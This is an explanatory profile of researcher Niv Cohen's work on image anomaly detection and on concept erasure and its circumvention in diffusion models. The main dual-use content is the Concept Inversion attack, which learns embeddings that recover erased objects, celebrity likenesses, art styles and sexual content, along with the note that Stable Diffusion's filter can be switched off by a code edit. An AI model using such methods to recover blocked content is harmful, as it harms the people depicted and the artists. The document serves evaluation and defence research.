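# Niv Cohen's research on concept erasure, anomaly detection and image watermarking

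## Who is Niv Cohen, and how did he come to study the safety of image models?

Niv Cohen is a machine learning researcher who works mainly with images. He earned his doctorate at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and then worked at New York University (NYU). In AI safety, he is best known for papers he co-wrote on concept erasure, which means changing a trained image model, or how it runs, so that it no longer generates a chosen object, style, person or kind of content. The first was presented at the ICLR conference in 2024 and another at NeurIPS in 2025. Over the same period, he also worked on watermarks for generated images. His earlier research was on anomaly detection, which means spotting unusual items without knowing beforehand what they will look like.

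Cohen's *CV* lists a first degree in physics and mathematics (2014) and a master's in physics (2018), both from the Technion in Haifa, followed by a doctorate in computer science (2024), supervised by Yedid Hoshen, and a few months as an intern at Nvidia Research. He then did postdoctoral work at NYU with Chinmay Hegde, with whom he had first published in 2023, according to the entry *Niv Cohen* in dblp, a computer science bibliography. His present post is unclear. The VIDA Center's profile page, *Niv Cohen*, lists him among its alumni as a former research scientist in Hegde's group at NYU and gives no later employer, but his CV and the Technion's alumni page, *Niv Cohen*, still place him at NYU.

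On his homepage, *About me*, Cohen describes his focus as "detecting unexpected phenomena, with applications to scientific research and AI safety". A later version lists the behaviour of machine learning models before scientific data, and adds that he has won a Blavatnik Prize for Israeli doctoral students in computer science. It is hard to tell how deliberate his turn towards safety was, because almost all his papers are joint work. His anomaly detection papers do show what he meant by "unexpected" and where that idea had problems.

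### Finding the odd image out

These papers mostly deal with the case where the person building the detector has only normal images. A factory, for example, can photograph any number of sound products but not a defect that hasn't happened yet.

Bergman, Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection*, proposed a recipe with very little machinery. It starts from a large neural network that other people have already trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a big labelled collection of everyday objects. Without its last, classifying layer, the network turns any image into a list of numbers, the image's features. Images with similar content tend to have similar features, so one can treat every image as a point in a space and measure how far apart two of them lie. A new image $y$ with features $f_y$ then gets the score

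$$d(y)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{f\in N_k(f_y)}\lVert f-f_y\rVert^2,$$

where $N_k(f_y)$ stands for the $k$ nearest points among the normal images. A high score means that nothing in the normal collection resembles the new image closely, and the operator picks a threshold above which an image counts as anomalous. There is no training stage at all.

One test of this used CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Each class in turn served as the normal one, with the other nine as anomalies. The usual measure is ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen anomaly scores higher than a randomly chosen normal image, so guessing gives 50%. The method averaged 92.5%, against 90.1% for the best rival, which learned its features from the normal images alone. On a set of flower photographs with only ten training images per class, the gap was wider, 93.9% against 65.9%.

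Bergman and colleagues also tested the borrowed network on aerial photographs and microscope images of blood cells, which look nothing like ImageNet. They did this because ImageNet contains plenty of cats, flowers and cars, which might have given the network an unfair advantage on similar pictures. The borrowed features still performed clearly better. The method was still in use in 2025, when *Quantifying Statistical Significance of Deep Nearest Neighbor Anomaly Detection via Selective Inference* added a way to judge whether a detection by this kind of detector is statistically significant.

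### SPADE: locating the defect

A single score for a whole image is of limited use to an inspector trying to locate a scratch. One simple way to locate it is to line the image up with a similar normal one and subtract, but the result depends heavily on how one measures the difference. A product may also have several acceptable variants, and a small collection may contain no close match.

Cohen and Hoshen (2020), in *Sub-Image Anomaly Detection with Deep Pyramid Correspondences*, avoided this problem by matching regions instead of whole images. Their method, SPADE, first retrieves the normal images nearest to the suspect one (50 in the main experiment). It then pools the features from every position in those images into one gallery. The anomaly score at each position in the suspect image is the distance from its features to the closest entry in the gallery. One part of a hazelnut can therefore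 match one photograph while a neighbouring part matches another. A scratch has no close match in the gallery, so its score is high.

The features for each position come from three depths of the network. Early layers have fine resolution but cover little of the surrounding image, so their features alone aren't enough to tell whether an edge belongs there. Deep layers cover the whole object but blur its details. In the paper's tests, the combination beat any single layer on average.

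Their main benchmark was MVTec, which has fifteen classes of industrial textures and objects, with faults as slight as a scratched nut or a bent cable. SPADE reached an average pixel-level ROC-AUC of 96.0%, against 89% for the best earlier method. That measure favours large defects, as they acknowledge, so they also used one that gives small defects more weight. SPADE led on that too, with 91.7% against 85.7%. An older method did better on some classes, such as tiles and wood.

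### PANDA: adapting the features without ruining them

SPADE and its predecessor left the borrowed network exactly as they found it. Reiss, Cohen and colleagues (2020), in *PANDA*, asked whether further training on the normal images would help. The natural goal is to pull the features of normal images together, so that anything else lies visibly outside the cluster. With $\psi(x)$ for the features of image $x$ and $c$ for a fixed central point, this means minimising the compactness loss

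$$L_{\text{compact}}=\sum_{x}\lVert\psi(x)-c\rVert^2 .$$

The network can reduce this loss to zero by mapping every input to the centre $c$, but then anomalies can't be distinguished from normal images. Because the training set contains no anomalies, the loss doesn't penalise this outcome. Reiss and colleagues found that the collapse happens gradually. Early in training, normal images move towards the centre faster than anomalies do, which makes anomalies easier to detect. Later the anomalies move there too, and the advantage disappears.

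The simplest remedy is to stop early, after 15 passes through the data on CIFAR-10. Choosing the right moment would ordinarily take a validation set with some anomalies in it, which is precisely what the setting rules out. The authors therefore offered two alternatives. One saves copies of the network at intervals, scores each test image with every copy relative to the average training image, and keeps the highest relative score. The other adds a penalty for moving the network's weights away from their original values,

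$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2,$$

where $\theta_i$ is the original value of a weight, $\theta_i^*$ its new value, and $F_i$ an estimate of how much that weight mattered for the original ImageNet task. Weights that mattered a lot become stiff, and the rest can move.

With this penalty, PANDA reached 96.2% on CIFAR-10, up from 92.5% for the same kind of features without adaptation. The gain is real, but it somewhat overstates how much adaptation helps. On the four other datasets compared, switching to pretrained features raised the score more than adapting them did, and on CIFAR-100 adaptation added nothing (94.1% either way). On photographs of cats and dogs, adaptation with early stopping scored 91.9%, below the 96.0% of the unadapted network.

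### Red PANDA and the question of what counts as different

Bergman and colleagues had remarked in passing that anomaly detection is "often poorly specified". A small example shows how deep that problem goes.

Suppose every normal photograph in a training set shows car model A from the front, and a new photograph shows the same model from the side. The training photographs alone can't determine whether the new one is an anomaly. One rule could flag any car that isn't model A, and another could flag any view that isn't frontal. Both rules label every training photograph as normal, and adding a million more frontal photographs of model A wouldn't change that. They give different answers only for images outside the training set, such as this one. The right rule depends on what the user is checking for. A dealer checking that the right cars have arrived wants the first rule, while an engineer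 checking that a fixed camera hasn't slipped wants the second.

A nearest-neighbour detector still gives the side view a score. That score depends on the feature space, and ImageNet features emphasise the main object in a picture over other properties. Choices that other people made for another purpose therefore bias the detector towards the dealer's rule.

In *Red PANDA*, Cohen, Kahana and Hoshen (2022) proposed that the operator of an anomaly detector should specify which properties to ignore. They call these nuisance attributes, or nuisance factors, meaning ways in which images vary that should not count towards calling one anomalous. The operator can often name an irrelevant property, but usually can't list all the relevant ones because anomalies are by nature unforeseen. Their example is a detector for traffic violations whose training videos happen to show only women driving taxis and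 only men driving buses. An ordinary detector is likely to flag a woman lawfully driving a bus because it hasn't seen that combination before.

Red PANDA needs a label for the nuisance factor in each training image, such as the camera angle. Training takes each labelled group separately and spreads its images' features evenly over the surface of a sphere. If every group covers the sphere in the same way, an image's position reveals little about which group it came from. To keep the network from discarding useful information as well, a second network has to rebuild each image from its features plus the nuisance label, which is possible only if the features retain everything except the nuisance. The method then scores images by their nearest neighbours, as before. Cohen and his coauthors acknowledge that matching the groups' overall distributions does not guarantee that two images of the same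 car from different angles end up in the same place, though they found that this often happens.

They tested the method on Cars3D, a set of synthetic images that vary in car model and camera angle. They treated five car models as true anomalies. For each camera angle, they also withheld images of one ordinary model from training, which created test images that were new only in their combination of model and angle. Red PANDA separated true anomalies from normal images with a ROC-AUC of 0.985, compared with 0.946 for plain nearest neighbours. When the test was to separate the harmless new combinations from familiar images, Red PANDA scored 0.506 and plain nearest neighbours scored 0.564. The ideal score on this test is 0.5, because it means the new combinations cause no extra false alarms.

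Cars3D is an easy case, however. On a set of shoe photographs and sketches, Red PANDA scored 0.781 on true anomalies, where plain nearest neighbours did no better than chance, but it still raised many false alarms on harmless combinations, at 0.711. Cohen and colleagues warn that methods of this kind work less well on uncurated images, and they expect worse results when the groups have little in common. The one-view example above is beyond that limit. An operator could settle the definition by declaring that the view doesn't matter, but with only frontal photographs, the training has no second group to match.

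### The turn to safety

"This Is My Unicorn, Fluffy", a 2022 paper that Cohen wrote with Rinon Gal and others, is the most direct technical link between this work and image generators. It describes how to teach a frozen vision-language model to recognise a user's own possessions by adding new words to its vocabulary. Gal was also the lead author of the paper that introduced textual inversion, which does much the same for image generators. Cohen and his co-authors later used textual inversion to test models after concept erasure.

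By 2024 he was also active in red teaming, the practice of attacking a system on purpose to find its faults. He was one of eight organisers of a workshop on 15 December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large annual machine learning conference. The workshop's page, NeurIPS's *Red Teaming GenAI*, lists the others as Valeriia Cherepanova, Bo Li, Yifei Wang, Yisen Wang, Avital Shafran, Nil-Jana Akpinar and James Zou. The organisers wanted to know how to identify risks in new systems "before they cause harm during deployment". Most of the programme dealt with language models, though the posters included one on red teaming diffusion models and one on attacking "unlearning", the attempt to remove knowledge from a trained model.

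Earlier that year, by his account on *About me*, his team with Yuval Lemberg, Hestia, came first in defence and third in attack at the SaTML competition on guarding and extracting secrets in language models. Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues (2024) report in *Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* that 163 teams registered.

### How a text-to-image diffusion model works

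The erasure and watermarking papers concern diffusion models, image generators that start from random noise and remove noise step by step until an image appears. Developers train one by taking a real image $x_0$ and mixing it with random noise $\varepsilon$ in varying proportions,

$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon ,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the step number $t$ rises, so that at the last step almost nothing of the image remains. They then adjust a neural network until it can predict, from the noisy mixture, the step number and a caption, which noise went in.

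To generate an image, the program works in the opposite direction, starting from an array of random numbers called the initial noise. The network predicts the noise in the array, and the program uses that prediction to compute a slightly cleaner array. After a few dozen such steps, an image is left. Many models, including Stable Diffusion, do this on a compressed version of the image and expand it to full size at the end. In the common deterministic variant, only the initial noise is random, so the same noise, prompt and settings produce the same image. Changing only the noise gives a different picture of the same subject.

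The prompt enters as numbers. The model splits it into words or pieces of words and looks up a word embedding for each, a list of numbers (768 of them in early versions of Stable Diffusion) by which the model represents that word. A text encoder combines these embeddings into a representation of the whole prompt, which feeds into the noise predictor at every step. To strengthen its influence, the program usually makes two predictions per step, one with the prompt, $\varepsilon_{c}$, and one with an empty prompt, $\varepsilon_{\varnothing}$, and exaggerates the difference:

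$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon_{\varnothing}+w\,(\varepsilon_{c}-\varepsilon_{\varnothing}).$$

A weight $w$ above 1 pushes the image harder towards the prompt. A negative weight pushes it away from the prompt, which some erasure methods exploit.

Noise inversion estimates a finished image's initial noise by running the deterministic steps backwards, which is possible because they follow a fixed formula. The result is only approximate. An exact backward step would need the network's prediction for the noisier array, but that array is still unknown, so the usual method uses the prediction for the cleaner array instead. Each error is small because neighbouring steps differ little, but the errors add up, and someone who has only the image must also guess the prompt or leave it blank.

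How much of this a user can control depends on their access to the model. A company that offers its model only through a website controls the whole process and can refuse a prompt or block an image before anyone sees it. Stable Diffusion is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its parameters, run them and change them. Its safety filter is a separate component that a user can switch off with a small edit to the code. The user can also choose the initial noise, retrain the network on new pictures, or feed in a word embedding that corresponds to no existing word. Blocking the word for a forbidden subject therefore does little, because a user can supply an embedding instead of typing the word.

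## Do concept erasure methods remove a concept from an image model?

The methods published in 2023 mostly did not remove the concept from the model. They usually kept it out of the images when the prompt named it, but the model could still generate it from other inputs. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024) showed this for seven methods in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods for Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Cohen was one of the five authors.

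### Why erase a concept after training?

The most direct way to keep a subject out of a model's images is to keep it out of the training data. But filters miss a lot in huge image collections, and a developer who discovers a problem late has to retrain the model. According to *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), training Stable Diffusion 2.0 on filtered data took 150,000 GPU hours. On the paper's 4,703 test prompts, the model still produced 417 images of the kind the filtering targeted, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

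Concept erasure instead modifies the finished model, which takes far less compute. Kim and Qi (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, add that watermarks and similar tracing tools help only once a harmful image exists, while erasure is meant to prevent the image. Erasure also appealed for open-weight models because users can remove Stable Diffusion's safety filter, whereas a change to the weights is part of every copy of the model. Gandikota and colleagues even wrote that their method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights".

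### Changing the weights or steering the output

Pham and colleagues tested seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion, which were all the ones they knew of by 19 September 2023. Five change the model's weights: Erased Stable Diffusion, Unified Concept Editing, Selective Amnesia, Ablating Concepts and Forget-Me-Not. The other two, Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, don't change the weights but steer each denoising step away from the concept.

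Erased Stable Diffusion is the method of Gandikota and colleagues, and it needs nothing but the concept's name. A frozen copy of the original model makes the two noise predictions that guidance uses, $\varepsilon_c$ with the concept's name as the prompt and $\varepsilon_\varnothing$ with an empty one. Training then adjusts a second copy until its own prediction for that name points away from the concept:

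$$\varepsilon_c^{\text{new}}=\varepsilon_{\varnothing}-\eta\,(\varepsilon_{c}-\varepsilon_{\varnothing}),$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength of the push. This is guidance with a negative weight, made permanent. The formula fixes only what the model should predict when it receives the concept's name. Because different prompts share the same weights, the change may spill over to other inputs, but nothing in the objective requires it to.

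Negative Prompt comes from the community of Stable Diffusion users. It changes the ordinary guidance formula by putting the unwanted concept where the empty prompt would be,

$$\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon_{n}+w\,(\varepsilon_{p}-\varepsilon_{n}),$$

with $\varepsilon_p$ for the prediction given the user's prompt and $\varepsilon_n$ for the prediction given the unwanted concept. Each step then moves towards the prompt and away from the concept. If someone asks for exactly the unwanted concept, however, the two predictions coincide and the bracket vanishes. What remains is the model's plain prediction for that concept, without the usual exaggeration. This may be part of the reason why Negative Prompt turned out to be the leakiest of the seven even against direct requests.

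### Concept Inversion

Pham and colleagues suspected that all these methods worked like a filter on the input. The methods' inventors had mostly tested their models with the concept's name and closely related prompts. A model that had lost only the link between the name and the concept would have passed those tests, even though it still retained the concept.

To look for another way in, the team used textual inversion, which learns a new word embedding from a few example images. Take pictures $x_0$ of the concept, add noise $\varepsilon$ to get $x_t$, and search for the embedding $v$ that best helps the model predict that noise:

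$$v_*=\arg\min_{v}\;\mathbb{E}_{x_0,\varepsilon,t}\,\lVert\varepsilon-\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,v,t)\rVert^2 .$$

Developers first train a diffusion model's weights $\theta$ by minimising the same loss on different pictures. This search keeps those weights frozen and adjusts only $v$. If it succeeds on photographs of parachutes, $v_*$ works in prompts as a new word for "parachute". Concept Inversion applies this search to an erased model.

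The attacker in this set-up has the erased model's weights, knows which erasure method the developer used, can find example images and has a fair amount of computing power. The attacker is not allowed to change the weights, because someone who could might retrain the model on pictures of the concept, and success would then show little about what the erasure had left behind.

These assumptions fit someone who has downloaded an open-weight model, but not a visitor to a website that accepts only typed words. The team concedes in the appendix that the attack has "limited practicality". It makes even less sense against the two steering methods, because a person who runs the model at home can just leave the steering out. The experiment on those methods helps explain how they work, but it doesn't represent a realistic threat. Ordinary textual inversion failed against both, so the team had to adapt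 the search to each.

### What came back

All the main experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4. For objects, the team erased ten ImageNet classes one at a time, generated 500 images per object, and counted how often a standard image classifier put the right object first. The unerased model scored 77.9% on average. The October 2023 version of the paper, in which Pham and colleagues set out the results for all seven methods side by side, has these averages:

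| Method | What it alters | Prompt names the object | After Concept Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased Stable Diffusion | weights | 0.2% | 60.1% |
| Unified Concept Editing | weights | 2.9% | 59.4% |
| Ablating Concepts | weights | 0.04% | 45.5% |
| Forget-Me-Not | weights | 3.9% | 44.6% |
| Selective Amnesia | weights | 10.6% | 40.3% |
| Negative Prompt | steering only | 28.6% | 76.2% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium strength) | steering only | 23.0% | 79.5% |
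| Mean of the seven | | 9.89% | 57.94% |

Parachutes under Erased Stable Diffusion are the clearest case of an erased concept being recovered. The original model drew a recognisable parachute 96.2% of the time. After erasure the figure was 0.0%, and with the learned embedding it was 94.2%. Other objects came back less completely. Under the same method, golf balls fell from 96.2% to 0.0% and returned to only 28.6%. The original model drew a recognisable cassette player only 6.4% of the time, so the 6.2% reached with the embedding does not show that the attack failed.

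The team's copies of Erased Stable Diffusion were more thoroughly erased than the inventors' own, judging by how often the classifier still recognised the erased object, so the team does not seem to have attacked badly erased models. Gandikota and colleagues, who invented the method, had reported that the classifier recognised the object in 12.6% of images on average, with rates of 23.8% for parachutes and 54.2% for churches. They noticed that their method sometimes removed only a distinctive part of an object, such as the crosses on churches, and left the rest of the building.

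The pattern was similar for people and art. A celebrity detector recognised Brad Pitt or Angelina Jolie in about 8% of images when the prompt gave the name, and in 65.6% after Concept Inversion. (The 2023 text gives 67.13% after Concept Inversion, which is the mean for the four methods in the final version's main text. The mean for those methods before Concept Inversion is 12.52%.) For artistic styles, 50 participants compared a test image with five real works and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the style matched. The mean rating rose from 1.31 to 3.7. Sexual content also returned on average, though barely at all under Selective Amnesia.

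### What did not come back

Pham and colleagues' claim that all seven methods can be "fully circumvented" is stronger than the results in their tables. With Forget-Me-Not, the search recovered no churches, no English springers (a breed of spaniel) and only one chain saw in 500 images. With Selective Amnesia, the recovery rate was 2.0% for chain saws and 8.2% for springers. The strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion also resisted the search in many cases, although it could change an image's content entirely.

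Pham's team argues that the models that withstood the attack were damaged in general. The Forget-Me-Not models that resisted also did badly on unrelated images, and some models produced pictures full of artifacts. If so, the churches may be missing more because the image generator is broken than because the erasure succeeded. This reading is reasonable, but the evidence for it is mostly a selection of sample images. The testers may also have caused part of the damage. Forget-Me-Not's inventors had released training scripts only for erasing people, so Pham's team had to choose the settings for objects, and they adjusted them until the erasure looked effective. Someone with more experience of the method might have erased churches with less damage to the model.

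A failed search is weak evidence that a concept is gone. The search may have got stuck, or the concept may be reachable only through an input other than a word embedding. *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2025) examined nine erasure methods and six concepts, searching for a suitable initial noise instead of a word, and found that information about the erased concept persisted. A search can also seem to find a concept that the model doesn't contain. *TINA+* (2026) points out that standard noise inversion can seem to recover the concept even from a random diffusion model, so a recovery is weak evidence that the concept survived erasure unless the same procedure fails on a model never trained on the concept.

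### Did the search find the concept or teach it?

The same worry applies to Concept Inversion, and it is the main objection to the paper. People invented textual inversion to make a model draw things it had no word for, such as somebody's own toy or a new character. The erased model may therefore have learned what a parachute looks like from the example photographs. If so, the 94.2% would not be evidence of what the erasure had left in the weights.

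The learned embedding does more than restore the old link between the words and the concept. Under Safe Latent Diffusion, it produced recognisable chain saws 86.6% of the time, compared with 68.6% for the original model prompted with ordinary words. Participants also rated the recovered art styles as closer to the real artists' work than the original model's imitations. The embedding may simply be a more precise prompt than an English noun, since the search fitted it to actual pictures, but it certainly carries some information from them.

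In one of two controls, Pham and colleagues applied textual inversion to four film characters using Stable Diffusion with no concepts erased. Sonic and Miles Morales appear many times in LAION-5B, a collection of web images that they searched as a guide to the training data. Gwen Stacy hardly appears there, and Spider-Man 2099 doesn't appear at all because his film came out after the collection did. Textual inversion worked much worse for Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099 than for the other two.

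In the other, cleaner control, the team trained two small diffusion models from scratch on handwritten digits, one on all ten digits and one without zeros, and then tried to learn an embedding for zero in each. The result was again worse for the model trained without zeros.

Both controls support the paper's conclusion, and they matter beyond this paper, because if textual inversion could produce any concept, filtering the training data would be no protection either. But the results are shown as sample pictures, without a success rate, and worse pictures don't prove that the search can't succeed. The paper doesn't run the same search on a full-sized model trained without parachutes and score it with the same classifier. If that model reached 10%, most of the 94.2% would have to come from knowledge the erasure had left in place, whereas 70% would make the headline result much weaker. The training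 data contains many things that resemble a common object such as a church, and a search might assemble one from towers, stone and pointed windows more easily than it could assemble an unfamiliar film character.

The team also took embeddings learned on models with Van Gogh's style erased and used them in the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, where they again produced the style. In 2023 the team had concluded that erasure merely remapped the concept to new embeddings. In the final version they say, more cautiously, that "some degree of input filtering is occurring". The transfer fits that view well, since the same embeddings produce the style in both the original and the erased models. It is weaker evidence against the objection about teaching, because an embedding that described Van Gogh's style from scratch, in terms of brushstrokes and colours that both models know, would probably transfer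 as well.

A year later, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) found stronger evidence in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*. Concepts erased with Unified Concept Editing or Erased Stable Diffusion could return under the original prompt, without a search for an embedding. Because there was no search that could have taught the model these concepts again, at least these two methods had left the knowledge in the model.

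### "A false sense of security"

The paper's main conclusion is that erasing concepts after training "provides a false sense of security", which Pham and colleagues soften to "can provide" in their conference slides. On their project page, their short answer to whether current methods work is "sort of" and their long answer is "Not really".

Erasure did work against prompts that named the concept, even for kinds of concept that a method's inventors had never tried. That is useful to a company that accepts only typed prompts and mainly wants to prevent casual or accidental requests. Methods that change the model's weights worked much better in this respect than steering methods. With Negative Prompt, a steering method, the classifier still recognised French horns in 62.4% of images and the detector found the two celebrities in 44.7%, even without an attack.

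Hegde drew a much broader conclusion in a press release from NYU's Tandon School of Engineering before the conference in May 2024. He said Brad Pitt, for example, was very unlikely ever to get modern AI to forget his appearance, and that once models have reliably learned their concepts, it is "virtually impossible to fully excise any one concept from them". The experiments show only that seven early methods failed, to varying degrees, on one model. His suggestion to change the training itself is sensible, though the experience with Stable Diffusion 2.0 suggests that it isn't guaranteed to work. The press release also says the team recovered hate symbols and trademarked objects, but the paper tested neither category.

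### Replies, newer methods and newer models

Rohit Gandikota and David Bau, who had worked on both Erased Stable Diffusion and Unified Concept Editing, came closest to replying when they joined Pham, Hegde and Cohen as co-authors of the 2025 paper. In it, Lu and colleagues repeated the textual inversion test on ten objects and three art styles. The concept returned in 71.2% of images under Unified Concept Editing and in 31.8% under the variant of Erased Stable Diffusion that Pham's team had used for objects. The basic finding held up, though the second figure is about half the 60.1% in the earlier paper. As of August 2026, the project page by Gandikota and colleagues still described their method as "not easy to circumvent because it modifies weights". Kim and Qi's survey describes the method as making concepts "irrecoverable" but also covers the attacks that recover them.

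Later tests by other groups mostly agree with the 2024 paper. *M-ErasureBench* (2025), which tests models with learned embeddings and inverted noise as well as text, found that erased models suppress a concept under simple prompts but fail against the other two kinds of input. The problem also extends beyond the older Stable Diffusion models. *Erased, But Not Forgotten* (2025) reports that erased versions of Flux, which has a newer architecture, remain unsafe under attack.

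The rule that the attacker may not change the model's weights now also seems to favor the defenders. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) cites a study in which an erased concept reappeared after further training on unrelated data. People often retrain the open-weight models they download, so a user could undo an erasure without meaning to.

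Some erasure methods now include the attack as a step. PARSE, which Saha, Anguluri and Gaur (2026) propose in *To Erase, or Not to Erase*, first finds the words in the model's vocabulary that steer denoising in much the same way as the unwanted concept. It then removes the corresponding directions from the layers through which the prompt influences the image, while protecting the directions needed for other words. Next, it runs textual inversion on the edited model to search for an embedding that still produces the concept. If it finds one, PARSE removes that direction too, provided that enough of it lies outside the protected directions, and then searches again.

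Saha and colleagues report that this defence resists several attacks without degrading the model's other images. They say earlier methods tended to achieve only one of these goals, so a model that robustly erased "garbage truck" might also lose the ability to generate tow trucks. Because the defence trains against textual inversion, it should do well against that attack. An attack through the initial noise, or another input that the defender didn't search, would be a harder test.

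## How can one tell whether a concept is gone, and what does removing it cost?

No test so far can show that a concept is gone. Any probe that tries to bring out knowledge an erased model may still hold has the same two problems as Concept Inversion. It may miss a concept the model still holds, or supply one the model no longer has. Cohen and his co-authors took up the problem in two papers. In their tests, the erasure methods that best resisted attack also did the most damage to the model's other images.

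### Safety for more than a list of prompts

Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Concept Erasure Using Task Vectors*, began by asking what it would mean for an image model to be safe. Write $G(p)$ for the image a model makes from prompt $p$, and $U$ for the set of unwanted images. Most erasure methods in effect take a fixed set $C$ of prompts related to the concept and try to lower

$$S_{\text{conditional}}=\max_{p\in C}P\big(G(p)\in U\big).$$

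This guarantees nothing about prompts outside $C$. Averaging over the prompts that people actually type wouldn't help much either, because attackers can change what they type once the defence is in place. The authors therefore proposed a criterion that covers every prompt up to a given complexity:

$$L_{\text{unconditional}}=\min\Big\{L:\max_{p\in D_L}P\big(G(p)\in U\big)>\varepsilon\Big\}.$$

Here $D_L$ contains the prompts of complexity $L$, which can mean their length or, for embeddings, the precision of their numbers. The result is the complexity of the simplest prompt that yields an unwanted image with a probability above $\varepsilon$, so a higher value means a safer model. The authors limit complexity because they suspect that, for some models, a long enough prompt can always produce unwanted content.

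They also considered "model innocence", which would require a model to behave like one that was never trained on an unsafe example. Filtering the training data aims for roughly this. But they argue that an innocent model may still be unsafe. If it has learned both "safe for work" and negation, it may be able to combine them and generate the opposite.

### Subtracting a concept from the weights

Their own erasure method starts by training a copy of the model on pictures of the unwanted concept. The task vector is the resulting difference in weights, and the edit subtracts a multiple of it from the original:

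$$\tau=\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}-\theta_{\text{original}},\qquad \theta_{\text{erased}}=\theta_{\text{original}}-\alpha\,\tau .$$

Gabriel Ilharco and others had already used this arithmetic on image classifiers and language models, where subtracting a task vector made the model worse at that task. For Stable Diffusion, Pham and colleagues used thirty pictures per concept, half real and half generated, each with an empty caption. Because the edit doesn't depend on any particular prompt, they hoped it would also work on prompts nobody had foreseen.

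To check this directly, they needed a model small enough to search thoroughly, so they trained a diffusion model on handwritten digits, with a prompt of only eight numbers. They erased the digit zero in two ways. They trained one version further to draw the other nine digits when given the prompt for zero, and made the second by subtracting a task vector. With the ordinary prompt for zero, the two versions were hard to tell apart. A classifier found a zero in 1.4% of the first version's images and 0.4% of the second's, compared with 98.2% for the original model. Both versions scored 97.3% on the other digits.

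The authors then searched a grid of prompts, with $L$ equally spaced values for each of the eight numbers. The grid has $L^8$ points, or 1,679,616 for $L=6$. At $L=5$, the search found prompts that made the retrained version draw a zero with very high probability. The task vector version remained much less likely to draw a zero at every value of $L$ tested.

This is the paper's best evidence that an edit can work beyond the prompts its makers considered, because the test didn't depend on guessing how an attacker would search. But a coarse grid can miss a prompt between its points, and Stable Diffusion's word embeddings contain far more than eight numbers.

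### Choosing how much to subtract

In a full-sized model, the hard part is choosing $\alpha$. If it is too small, the concept survives, and if it is too large, the model gets worse at everything else. The authors' solution, Diverse Inversion, uses textual inversion on the original model to find many embeddings $v_1,\dots,v_n$ that all produce the concept, subject to two conditions:

$$\text{Sim}(v_i,v_{\text{concept}})\in[a,b],\qquad \text{Sim}(v_i,v_j)\in[c,d]\quad(i\neq j).$$

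The first condition controls how similar each embedding is to the concept's name, and the second keeps the embeddings from being near-copies of one another. The study used 100 embeddings, spread across five ranges of similarity to the name.

For each candidate $\alpha$, they generated an image from every embedding and from the concept's name, used CLIP to score how well each image matched the name, and took the highest score. They then looked for an $\alpha$ that lowered this worst-case score without degrading images of six unrelated subjects, such as Brad Pitt and garbage trucks. The variety of embeddings mattered because, with fewer than five, a weak edit seemed to have erased Van Gogh's style even though Concept Inversion still brought it back. They also found that leaving some layers unedited could better preserve the unrelated subjects.

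A real attacker would search for embeddings in the model after erasure, but these embeddings come from the original model. The authors rely on an earlier finding that such embeddings often work on both models. They also attacked the models after erasure with Concept Inversion, which produced the erased object in only 0.2% of images on average, compared with 60.1% for Erased Stable Diffusion.

That figure makes the erasure look more complete than it was, because prompting with the object's name produced the object more often than the attack did. The name worked in 10.8% of images on average and in 26.1% for French horns, where Concept Inversion scored 0.0%. The attack's search missed this obvious input, so its failure is weak evidence that the model could no longer draw a French horn.

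### Avoidance and removal

When someone asks an erased model for a dog and gets a neat picture of something else, it is tempting to conclude that the erasure worked. But diffusion models also return neat pictures for gibberish. The substitute could mean that the model has lost the concept, or only that the prompt no longer leads there. In the paper they presented at NeurIPS in 2025, Lu and colleagues treat these as two mechanisms. Bayes' rule gives a compact way to see the difference:

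$$p(x\mid c)\propto p(x)\,p(c\mid x).$$

The first factor, $p(x)$, is how likely the model is to generate image $x$ without a prompt, and the second is how strongly the prompt $c$ favours that image. Guidance-based avoidance changes the second factor, so the model steers away from the concept when prompted for it but keeps its knowledge of the concept. Destruction-based removal lowers the first factor for images of the concept and leaves the prompt's influence intact.

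The two mechanisms should produce different test results. After avoidance, an unusual input or a visual hint may bring the concept back, and prompts that name it should produce varied substitutes, much like images made without a prompt. After removal, no input should bring the concept back. The prompt still steers the model towards where the concept used to be, so the model should repeatedly generate the same nearby alternative. Removal is also more likely to damage related concepts.

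Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on ten objects and three art styles. Unified Concept Editing (UCE) recalculates the layers through which the prompt influences the image. ESD-x, a variant of Erased Stable Diffusion, retrains only those layers, while ESD-u retrains more of the network. RECE repeatedly finds embeddings that bring the concept back and removes them by formula. STEREO searches for prompts that bring the concept back, then trains against them. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to make pictures of the concept less likely. The seventh method was the task vector edit.

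| Method | Erased concept recognised after textual inversion | Unrelated concepts recognised |
|---|---|---|
| UCE | 71.2% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 65.9% | 71.3% |
| RECE | 58.2% | 71.7% |
| ESD-u | 31.8% | 70.4% |
| STEREO | 6.3% | 52.8% |
| Task vector | 6.2% | 60.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 52.2% |

According to the appendix to the May 2025 preprint, the classification results cover only the objects, not the art styles. The classifier recognised these objects in 78.0% of images from the original model, before any were erased.

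The three methods that resisted the search did clearly worse on unrelated concepts, but the loss for a given amount of resistance varied. ESD-u cut recovery to less than half of ESD-x's rate and lost only 0.9 points on the other concepts. The task vector edit resisted about as well as STEREO but kept 7.6 points more. As with Forget-Me-Not, general damage to the model may account for some of the resistance.

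### What the probes ask

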